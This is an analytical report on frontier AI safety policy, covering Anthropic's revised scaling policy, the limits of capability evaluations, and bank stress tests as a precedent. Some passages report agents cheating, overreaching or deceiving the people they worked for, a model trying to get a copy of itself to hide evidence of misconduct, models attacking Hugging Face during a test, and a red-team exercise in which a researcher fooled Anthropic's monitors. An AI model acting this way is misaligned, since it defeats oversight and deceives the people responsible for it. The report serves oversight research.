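Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. The second includes security strong enough to resist state attackers. In their analysis for GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements, which it could loosen if competitors did not adopt similar ones, but now begins with weaker requirements, which it will tighten if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

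The commitment to pause is gone. In its place, Anthropic promises to publish more:

- A Risk Report every three to six months describes the company's models, the threats they might pose and the safeguards in place, and gives an overall assessment of the risk. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they add significantly to the risk.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic will grade its own progress, and the goals are not binding.

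If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in its governance, must approve the report. Outside review is required only if the model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that bear on international security and Anthropic also judges that it has significantly redacted the report. Neither the old policy nor the new one required outside review when METR reviewed part of the first report.

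Doubt about whether a model could help with biological weapons still leads to filters and tighter security. If a model crosses the threshold for automating research, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals on its roadmap. Under the old policy, it would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic also redefined that threshold. The old policy had a lower threshold, for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and a higher one, for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. The new policy keeps only the higher one, which it defines as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

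Evidence about that threshold can come from the pace of research as well as from test scores. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This resembles the threshold's definition, but METR used a different starting period, its range of plausible figures was wide, and faster progress can also come from more computing or more staff. Measuring real progress avoids saturation and the artificiality of a test, but it can leave a developer just as unsure whether the model has crossed the threshold.

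### Two readings of the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy at Anthropic, defends it as correcting design faults in the old one. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and says he never expected them to produce a voluntary pause across the industry. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to stop or slow down, at great cost and, in his view, for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

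A serious difficulty for the precautionary rule is that the people who decide whether they can rule out a danger also know the consequences if they can't. The harsher those consequences are, the more tempted they will be to conclude that the tests have ruled the danger out. Karnofsky expects staff to assess risk more honestly if their answer doesn't automatically stop the company's work.

He also thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough for serious risk to be prevented, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. Nine months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He argues that if the company had paused then, others would have seen it as a false alarm. He accepts that a pause by one company might be right in some future circumstances, but does not think anyone can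 reliably specify them in advance.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic would have had if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have used an escape clause in the old policy, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Using that clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own model added. The third option was to drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third, since they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused.

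GovAI's researchers still see a loss, because a company that stops work credibly signals that it takes the danger seriously, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release will not have the same effect. Many people had understood the old commitment as binding, and the researchers fault Anthropic for failing to correct that impression. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The researchers add that if only regulation can solve the problem of competitors who carry on, Anthropic should be pressing harder for it.

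They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's might imitate it by dropping their own commitments to pause, without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports. OpenAI had not done so when it paused some of its work on Astra, although it was rewriting its framework at the time.

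## The claim that evaluations are necessary but not sufficient

Anthropic's new policy relies on tests less than its old one did, but the company still runs them. Proponents often defend such partial reliance by saying that dangerous capability evaluations are necessary but not sufficient. In a footnote to its January 2025 article on the dangers of unreleased models, METR called testing before release "likely a necessary measure for responsibly developing and deploying powerful AI", but "insufficient to ensure safety on its own". It also wrote that companies should not stop running these tests.

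Other evaluators take a similar view. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from late 2024, says the science was too new for evaluations to certify a system as safe, but that independent evaluations were still critical for pushing companies to do better. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's researchers admitted in summer 2026 that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, after a model used inside the company did things that had not come up in its tests.

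Before 2025, AISI wrote that arguments based on capability evaluations "suffice" for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. It added that much more capable models might require other kinds of evidence. If a model is far too weak to cause a certain harm, stealing it or using it secretly won't change that. The claim that evaluations are not sufficient therefore applies to models that are near the dangerous level, or whose distance from it nobody can establish.

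### What testing is necessary for

A model can be safe even if nobody has tested it, so if METR meant otherwise, its claim would be false. The very small model that Riegler and colleagues studied found no confirmed software flaws on its own, and it would have been no more dangerous untested. Testing can also cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

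METR's word "responsibly" suggests a different meaning, that a company can't justifiably be confident a model is safe without testing it. This is plausible for a model that may be the most capable yet, but too strong for models in general. In its first year, AISI tested only systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, which it identified partly by how much computing power was used to train them. It admitted that this approach might miss dangerous systems. Still, it is reasonable to worry less about a model that is much smaller than others that testers have found harmless, though that confidence still comes from evaluations of the larger models.

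Confidence can also come from experience. Some of METR's confidence about Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came from months of public use. But a company has no such record on the day it releases a model, so most of the direct evidence about what the model can do then comes from tests.

Companies don't withhold a model just because a test shows a dangerous ability. OpenAI designated Astra Critical for hacking and then released it with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 after failing to rule out dangerous abilities. In both cases, the test results prevented only a release without the extra protections. Whether the released model was safe depended on how well those protections worked, which a capability test does not measure.

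Riegler and colleagues recount how a US export-control directive in June 2026 suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both models off for everyone to comply. Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government lifted the directive on 30 June based on a test of the models' safeguards rather than their capabilities, in which researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

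The weakest version of the claim is that tests are useful. METR's evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 was useful in this sense, although the model was already public. If tests were only useful, a company could reasonably skip one whenever it expected to learn too little to justify running it. METR rejects this and says that testing before release plays "a crucial role".

The most defensible version of the claim is that a company needs good evidence about a leading model's abilities before releasing it, and that if there is evidence of danger, it must delay the release until suitable safeguards are in place.

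### The argument step by step

The reasoning behind that version has six steps:

1. A company should release a model that might cause severe harm only if it has good reason to think the risk is acceptable.
2. For a leading model, that reason must include evidence about what the model can do, because the model's abilities determine what safeguards it needs.
3. Before release, most of that evidence can come only from tests.
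4. A responsible company must therefore test such a model before releasing it.
5. Tests can miss abilities, and some harms happen before release.
6. A company that has nothing but tests therefore lacks good reason to think the risk is acceptable, unless the model is far below the dangerous level.

Few proponents would dispute the first step, and their own concessions support the fifth. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third.

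Riegler and colleagues try to show from one fact, the elicitation gap, that evaluations are both necessary and insufficient. Their abstract uses "necessary but not sufficient" in a claim about restricting access to models, but they later apply the same reasoning to evaluations. They argue that testing is necessary because it is the only tool the developer has before release. It is insufficient because, once the model is released, the developer can't control the abilities it failed to measure, especially if anyone can download the model.

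If developers can't measure everything a model can do, test results alone can't settle whether it is safe, but that doesn't make testing necessary. Riegler and colleagues concede that this gap in measurement is also the best argument for restricting access, since a developer that can't tell what others will get out of a model has good reason to limit who can use it. The developer could do that without running any tests. The case for testing depends on their separate premise that a developer has no other way to learn about the model before release.

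They also say that, despite the gap, a developer should publish its results as a lower bound and explain how it obtained them. If the model stays on its servers, the developer should keep monitoring how people use it. If the developer will have no control after release, it should first test how much others could draw out of the model. They want independent testers to have the resources to try what the developer could not.

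### Requiring safeguards without evaluations

A government could skip the second step by requiring strong safeguards for every model above a certain size, whatever the model can do. Companies would not have to find out whether a model was dangerous, and underperforming on a test would not exempt a model from the safeguards.

Whether this is better than testing first depends on the cost of the safeguard. Suppose 20 models are above the size limit and four of them are dangerous. Testing costs $1 million per model, catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it flags 3.2 models and misses 1.6 dangerous ones. The table compares a $50 million filter with a $4 billion pause in development, and assumes that either would prevent the harm.

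| Safeguard | Cost if every model gets it | Cost if only flagged models get it | Saved per dangerous model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $1 billion | $180 million | about $510 million |
| Pause | $80 billion | $12.8 billion | about $42 billion |

Now suppose an unprotected dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. That is more than a company saves by leaving the filter off a model the test missed, so every model should get the filter. But it is much less than a company saves by not pausing, so companies should test first and pause only where the test finds danger. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The objection holds for protections cheap enough that companies can apply them to all their best models without waiting for results, but not for very expensive ones.

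Anthropic did something like this when it chose ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in advance, but it still needed tests to argue that the model did not need the more demanding ASL-4. METR made a similar distinction in its March 2025 advice to the US government, proposing to tie reporting and outside oversight to a model's scale, and security and other protections to its capabilities.

A size limit also assumes that smaller models are less capable and therefore less dangerous. This becomes less true as people find better ways to use small models. Riegler and colleagues' bug-finding pipeline, for example, used a model that would fall far below any plausible limit.

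*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that companies should test a model both with and without its safeguards. Tests without the safeguards don't show whether they work, and tests with them don't show how much harm could follow if someone got around them.

Tests of safeguards can also be badly wrong. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated attacks on each of two older models, seeking help with explosives, a phishing email and hacking. Another AI model judged that 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 had succeeded. One of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful instructions in any of them. The judge had often counted neatly structured refusals as compliance. On GPT-4o, 45.8% of attacks produced such instructions. Only one person checked the responses, though three automated graders using a published scoring guide also found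 GPT-4o much less safe than Claude Sonnet 4. A government that required safeguards instead of capability tests would depend heavily on measurements like these.

### What has to be added

Almost no precaution is sufficient on its own, so the claim that evaluations are not sufficient is not very informative without an account of what else is needed. Proponents have named several things, some of which themselves depend on evaluations.

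| Addition | What it covers that a test of the finished model does not | How far it relies on evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | How an ability could lead to harm in the world | Partly, to establish whether a model has that ability |
| Forecasts | Models that nobody has trained yet | Heavily, since most trends come from earlier test results |
| Security | Theft of the model's weights | Only to decide how much protection is enough |
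| Monitoring | Misbehaviour during training and internal use | Partly, because someone must test whether the monitors work |
| Incident records | What models did in real work | Very little |
| Assessment of a whole company | Unreleased models and how staff use them | Substantially |

AISI considers risk modelling essential, because without it "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks". For example, it found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how much the model could help an attacker in another.

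Advocates of forecasting want to use it before any model exists to test. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, has a section headed "Safety testing before deployment: necessary but not sufficient". Its author, David Janků, wants governments to decide in advance which systems are too dangerous to build, and to require guarantees of safety before development begins. One of his reasons is that future AI agents may keep learning after release, so a test of the original version would no longer apply to the model people are using. But governments would have to predict what a proposed system could do, largely from tests of earlier systems.

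METR's assessments of whole companies go furthest in combining these parts. METR (2025) planned to base them on evidence from real-world effects, capability evaluations, extrapolation and information from the companies. In 2026, METR said this approach looked "much more promising" for assessing the risks of misaligned models than judging a single model at its release.

METR's first assessment asked three questions about the AI agents working inside the companies: what harm they could do, whether they might try, and whether they would get away with it. To judge what harm the agents could do, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, along with company information and public evidence. To judge whether they might try, it relied mainly on real incidents and gave little weight to tests of the models' propensities. To judge whether they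 would get away with it, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model and trying to defeat the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, because the monitors can read the models' reasoning.

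The assessment therefore depended on evaluations at several points and shares some of their weaknesses. If a model hides an ability from testers, a forecast based on test scores will probably miss it too. Security and incident records help more in that case, because strong protection makes a model's weights harder to steal whether or not anyone knows what the model can do, and incidents can reveal an ability that the tests missed. But a company can record an incident only after something has gone wrong, and only if it notices.

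Testing before release can't settle whether better-behaved future models have only learned to evade monitoring, a worry METR (2026) raised in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents OpenAI shared included the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR wrote that the worry about future models was "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because checking it requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

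Nobody is clearly responsible for testing the harness, the agent software that other people build around a model. In early 2026, AISI and its international partners agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but had not settled how. Riegler and colleagues think the duty should fall on whoever controls the system and can foresee what it will do, but they find no clear place in European law for someone who only builds a harness. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidance, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and building a harness uses no training computing.

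### When testing crowds out the other parts

Even if proponents name the other parts, companies and legislators may still neglect them once a model has passed its tests. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a May 2026 commentary by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, argues that American lawmakers' focus on testing public products before release misses the most significant risks. It cites METR's first company assessment, which documented 44 incidents of AI agents cheating, overreaching or deceiving the people they worked for.

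METR had made a similar complaint in 2025, calling the other policies "much more neglected". In early 2025, UK AISI warned in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that models' abilities were outgrowing the means of controlling them. By then, AISI was funding and doing research on safeguards as well as measuring risks.

This objection is about how people use the tests, and the claim could still be true. The strength of the objection depends on whether testing takes money and attention from other precautions. Evaluators do seem to be shifting some of their own effort to other work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to study incidents inside a company, whether its AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. None of these is a standard test of a finished model,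 although METR still ran one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Both kinds of work need skilled staff and access from the same companies, so METR can't expand one without taking some resources from the other.

Evaluators can also wrongly assume that more testing can replace other safety measures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. It recommends a "layered" approach that combines automated tests with other methods, such as expert assessments, uplift trials and attacks on a model's safeguards. These methods would correct some errors in the automated tests, but a company that used all of them would still need to secure the model's weights and monitor its own staff's use of the model.

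### Tests that never change a decision

If a test always leads to the same decision, a company could run it faithfully and act exactly as it would have without it. A test could always lead to the same decision because no model ever shows the dangerous ability, or because the test is saturated and every model does.

At least some tests have met this standard. Anthropic's results were incomplete, but because of them it treated Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 differently when it might otherwise have treated them alike. OpenAI paused some of its work because of its doubts about Astra.

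In the system AISI described in 2024, quick automated tests came first and took a few days. If the results were concerning or surprising, AISI spent a week or two on more careful testing by hand. If that also raised concerns, it could spend several weeks on experts' attempts to misuse the model and trials with people. The quick tests save effort only if they separate the models that need slower testing from those that don't. Anthropic's quick biology tests no longer do this well, because its models pass most of them.

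Evaluations are therefore necessary only if their results are still uncertain and would affect what the company does. A law could require companies to run a saturated quiz before every release, and they could all comply without learning anything. They might still learn something from slower tests, but AISI said it did not yet know how far quick tests could substitute for slow ones, or when they would miss a danger that slow ones would detect.

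## Bank stress tests and their record

Bank supervisors have for years used imperfect tests to decide what companies must do, which is why some people cite them as a precedent for AI evaluations. In a supervisory stress test, a regulator estimates whether each large bank would still have enough capital after a hypothetical severe recession. American supervisors used such a test in 2009 to calm a panic, and have since used others to set each large bank's capital requirement. Supervisors have also given good marks to institutions that collapsed soon afterwards.

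### What capital is

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with money it owes to depositors and other lenders, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is roughly what "capital" means. A bank that has $170 billion of assets and owes $158 billion has $12 billion of capital. The bank lends or invests this money like the rest, rather than keeping it in a vault.

Capital matters because shareholders take losses first. If a bank has $12 billion of capital and borrowers fail to repay $5 billion, it still has $7 billion and can pay everyone it owes. If they fail to repay $15 billion, the bank owes more than it owns, and depositors who suspect this have good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

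Some assets are riskier than others, so regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) explains that US rules count Treasury bonds at 0% of their value, most mortgages at 50% and most corporate loans at 100%. Suppose the bank has $40 billion in Treasury bonds, $60 billion in mortgages and $70 billion in corporate loans. Its risk-weighted assets are $100 billion (0 + 30 + 70), and its capital ratio is 12%.

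### From an imagined recession to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests the country's large banks every year. Its economists first write a scenario, which is not a forecast. In the one the Federal Reserve (2026) completed in February 2026, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock.

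Staff then use statistical models to estimate how much each bank would lose as borrowers defaulted and how much it would earn in the meantime. Earnings absorb some of the losses, and the rest reduce the bank's capital. Staff calculate the capital ratio for each quarter over a little more than two years and take the lowest.

Suppose that by the worst quarter the bank with $12 billion of capital has lost $8 billion on its loans and earned $5.1 billion. Its capital has fallen to $9.1 billion. If its risk-weighted assets are still $100 billion, its ratio has fallen from 12.0% to 9.1%. A recovery to 9.5% by the end of the scenario would not change the result.

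Since 2020 the Fed has used this drop to set each bank's stress capital buffer, the capital the bank must hold above a fixed minimum of 4.5%. The Fed adds four quarters of dividends to the drop, because a bank may keep paying shareholders as a recession begins. The buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. The table shows the calculation for the bank above and for a safer one.

| | Bank above | Safer bank |
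|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio at the start | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Lowest ratio in the scenario | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| Fall | 2.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Four quarters of dividends | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Fall plus dividends | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Stress capital buffer | 3.4% | 2.5% (the floor) |
| Requirement, including the 4.5% minimum | 7.9% | 7.0% |

The eight American banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system must also meet a surcharge. A bank whose capital ratio falls below its total requirement faces limits on dividends and share buybacks. Because the stress test result helps set that requirement, a bank that takes more risk usually has to hold more capital, even if it would easily survive the imagined recession.

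### The 2009 test

At the start of 2009, American unemployment was partway through a rise from 5% to 9% within a year, property and share prices had fallen sharply, and investors could not tell how much more the banks would lose. In February the government announced the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, a simultaneous test of the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets and more than half of its loans. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists worked on the test, according to Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009).

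Supervisors gave the banks two scenarios, the consensus forecast and a deeper, longer recession, along with ranges of likely loss rates. The ranges for the deeper recession included two-year losses of 18% to 20% on credit cards and 21% to 28% on subprime first mortgages. The banks estimated their own losses and earnings, and supervisors checked those figures against independent benchmarks and changed them where necessary. Each bank had to finish 2010 with a broad capital ratio above 6% and a ratio of common equity, the kind that absorbs losses first, above 4%.

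The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) gives the totals for the deeper recession.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Projected losses over 2009 and 2010 | 599.2 |
| Earnings available to absorb them, after additions to reserves | 362.9 |
| Extra common equity needed, based on end-2008 accounts | 185.0 |
| Amount already covered by asset sales, other transactions and early 2009 earnings | 110.4 |
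| Amount still to be raised | 74.6 |

The projected losses on loans were 9.1% over two years, higher than American commercial banks had suffered in any two-year period since 1921, including the early 1930s. All 19 companies had met the existing minimum capital standards at the end of 2008, many by a wide margin, but ten of them needed more common equity. Those ten had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out.

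In *Stress Testing Banks* (2013), Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the 2009 stress tests one of the critical turning points of the financial crisis. He said they had given anxious investors "credible information about prospective losses at banks". Supervisors normally keep such findings confidential, but this time they published loss estimates for each bank by type of loan, along with a paper on their methods. This let investors tell which banks needed money.

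The government had also made it safer to publish banks' capital shortfalls, because a bank that could not raise capital from private investors could get it from the Treasury. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, consider this backing critical to the programme's credibility and success. Without it, a published shortfall might have frightened investors away from the banks that most needed them.

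The test was also only one of several rescue measures. The Fed was lending to banks, the Treasury had already invested in them, and Congress had expanded deposit insurance, so nobody can say exactly how much of the recovery the test produced. By the end of 2012, the average ratio of common equity at 18 of the tested companies had risen from 5.6% to 11.3%, and their common equity had grown by nearly $400 billion. Bernanke gave stress testing some of the credit.

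### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

American supervisors had tied capital requirements to a stress test once before. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are two companies, created by the US government, that buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. In 1992 Congress set up the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and told it to base a capital rule on a stress test. The agency took almost a decade to finish the rule, which came into force in 2002. Several prominent economists concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

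Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac comfortably exceeded the requirement of their regulator's stress test in all 24 quarters that it was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, to find out what went wrong. OFHEO had estimated how often borrowers default from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, and never repeated the estimate. Lending changed a great deal in those years. In the older data, a borrower who had put down less than 10% of the price was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, that borrower was sixteen times as likely to default. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times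 what the model predicted, even when Frame and colleagues gave it actual house prices.

Simply re-estimating the model every quarter would have halved its errors after 2006. Frame and colleagues also examined when each version of the test would have shown that the companies needed more capital for these mortgages than the legal minimum of 0.45% of their value.

| Version of the test | First projected need above the minimum |
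|---|---|
| OFHEO's original model and house-price scenario | Third quarter of 2008, when the companies collapsed |
| The same model, re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated model with more data on borrowers, local prices and unemployment, plus the fall in house prices that really happened | Late 2006 |

The last version relies on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. OFHEO's scenario had them falling 11% from peak to trough, and they actually fell almost 18%. Frame and colleagues don't regard the gap alone as a flaw, since a supervisor who always assumed the worst would demand so much capital that the cost might outweigh the benefit. But they criticise the assumption that prices would rise for ten quarters before falling, because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years.

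The test also covered only the mortgages the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. In the 1990s, policymakers had considered adding future business to the test, but decided that guessing its size and quality would cause more trouble than it was worth.

OFHEO probably left the model alone partly because the law required the agency to publish it in full. OFHEO had printed every scenario, equation and estimate in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so any important change would have required a cumbersome new round of rule-making. An earlier warning would also have been hard to act on. The companies would have had to raise large sums quickly, charge more or shrink, and Frame and colleagues think the resulting tightening of mortgage credit might have made the crisis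 worse.

### Banks that passed in Europe, and one that never sat the test

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed seven. Ireland's two largest, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. By the end of November, Ireland had accepted an €85 billion international rescue, largely because its banks' property losses had become too large for the state to cover alone. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran a much tougher test on four lenders, including the two that had passed, and found that they needed another €24 billion.

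Supervisors ran a new European test in July 2011. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, had a capital ratio of 10.4% at the end of the test's hypothetical recession, about twice the pass mark of 5%. By October, the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg were breaking it up. Dexia had funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped renewing that debt as they became worried about its holdings of Greek and other government bonds. The test measured whether Dexia's capital could absorb losses, but not whether the bank could find cash if its lenders left.

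The same weakness destroyed Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. According to the Fed's review, published that April, the bank had failed its internal tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis, and it had not yet taken the Fed's supervisory test. Its first supervisory test would have come in 2024, because looser rules adopted in 2019 gave growing banks a long transition.

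An earlier test might not have helped, because interest rates fell during the recession in the Fed's main scenario, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. Rates still fall in the 2026 scenario. In its October note, the Levy Economics Institute argues that the Fed counts the extra income that banks earn from high rates but not the full loss in the value of their assets, partly because regulatory capital includes some of those losses only when a bank sells the assets. The institute would like a scenario in which rising costs keep inflation and interest rates high while unemployment rises.

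The latest results are consistent with that criticism. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks it tested would stay above their minimum requirements, despite more than $708 billion in loan losses. Their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 in 2024. Higher interest income more than offset larger loan losses and smaller gains on bonds. Banks that earn more can absorb more losses, so the result is not simply an error. But it doesn't show how banks would fare in a recession in which interest rates stay high, the kind that would most hurt a bank like Silicon Valley Bank.

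### What supervisors concede

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), who worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, make the most sweeping admission in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*. To their knowledge, no stress test of a whole financial system before the 2008 crisis had identified the danger building up. The tests had instead "lulled policymakers and market participants into a false sense of security". They cite the International Monetary Fund's report of 19 August 2008 that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

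They think this was bound to happen because most models assume that losses grow roughly in proportion to the shock, while in a crisis losses cause further losses. A bank that runs short of cash sells assets, the sales push prices down, and lower prices weaken other banks. An ordinary shock can break the system this way, but a proportional model shows serious damage only if supervisors assume an enormous one.

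A financial system also looks strongest just before a crisis, when credit is growing, asset prices are high and few borrowers default. Supervisors who propose a disastrous scenario at that point may not be believed. Before the crisis, the interest rate at which banks lent to one another usually exceeded a near-riskless benchmark by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. During the crisis the gap passed 3 points, which Borio and colleagues say nobody would have taken seriously beforehand.

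*Macro stress tests and crises* (2009), an article in the same institution's quarterly review, compares simple stress tests with many past banking crises and reaches a similar result. Unless the economy was already weak, the great majority of scenarios based on historical data were milder than what followed.

Financial innovation makes stress tests less reliable, because a new product has no record of losses. Borio and colleagues tested a portfolio of securities backed by pools of loans as many banks would have done in early 2007, by treating them like corporate bonds with the same credit rating. They applied the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and price falls three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. The test result was worse than what happened for securities with the top rating, but much milder for every other rating.

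Borio and colleagues are more positive about tests run once a crisis has begun. By then supervisors know which assets are in trouble, the economy is already weak, and banks are less able to dismiss a harsh scenario. That fits the difference between the 2009 test and the one that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed, although the Treasury's money also helped in 2009. Borio and colleagues see some benefit even in quiet times, because running a test exposes missing data and gives economists, risk managers and supervisors a common language. But they remain sceptical that such tests will give reliable early warnings, and say the tests should complement other tools rather than replace them.

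In 2013 Bernanke admitted that stress test scenarios could not cover every risk, such as legal costs particular to one bank, and that unforeseen events were inevitable. His answer was for banks to keep their capital high in any case.

Bernanke also described a dilemma about secrecy. The Fed did not publish its models in full, and bankers complained that they faced a "black box". If the Fed did publish them, banks might drop their own models and copy the Fed's, which would make the test easier to pass. Every bank would then have the same blind spots, a condition he called a "model monoculture".

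### How American supervisors improved the test

In 2009, supervisors had little time and had to start from the banks' estimates. By 2013 the Fed was using more than 40 models of its own and collecting data on more than 350 million consumer loans and 200,000 commercial ones. Experts who did not work on the tests checked the models, and an outside council advised on them. Banks also had to write scenarios for their particular risks and publish their own loss estimates alongside the Fed's.

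The Fed also tried to keep its scenarios severe when the economy was strong. If the hypothetical recession always worsened current conditions by the same amount, the test would be easiest in a boom, when banks should be building up capital. In the 2026 test's scenario, unemployment peaked at 10% regardless of how low it started.

These changes deal well with the failure to update a model. They help less with a run on deposits, because the test still measures capital rather than cash, or with a kind of recession that the scenario leaves out.

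### Public models and averaged results

The banks eventually won their argument about secrecy. In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise the programme, citing changes in administrative law. Banking groups soon sued, arguing that the scenarios should go through public comment, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging results over two years, and that October it proposed being more open about its models.

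On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board voted six to one to adopt both changes, according to Campbell (2026), *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and any material changes to the models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* adds that banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks instead of one, and that the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss. From 2028, the Fed will base each bank's buffer on the average of its two latest test results. The Fed expects the changes together to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total.

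Averaging matters most when a bank's risk is changing. Suppose the capital ratio of the bank in the earlier example falls 2.9 points in one year's test, the bank then makes riskier loans, and the ratio falls 4.9 points in the next test. With dividends of 0.5 points, the latest result alone would give a buffer of 5.4%. The average gives 4.4% (3.9 + 0.5), so the bank needs $1 billion less capital for a year. If the following test again shows a fall of 4.9 points, the buffer rises to 5.4%.

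Averaging also slows reductions in required capital. The Levy Economics Institute points out that the projected falls in banks' capital have recently been shrinking, so averaging would currently require slightly more capital than the newest result alone. If the test began to pick up risks it had previously missed, averaging would require less capital than the newest result alone.

Michael Barr, the governor who led the review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, voted against the rules. He said they would significantly weaken the test and might leave the country relying on one that lacked credibility. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he argues that public comment on the models will cause the tests to stagnate, as OFHEO's did, and that this had already begun. In February the board voted to keep each bank's existing buffer until 2027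 so that the public could comment on the models. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defended the delay as a chance to correct any deficiencies in them.

Under the new rules, the Fed can still propose changes to its models every year, whereas OFHEO never re-estimated its model. Comments from banks and academics could also expose errors that the Fed's staff have missed. But banks have more reason to object to changes that would raise their requirements than to changes that would lower them, and the freeze shows that consultation can hold up a whole year's results.

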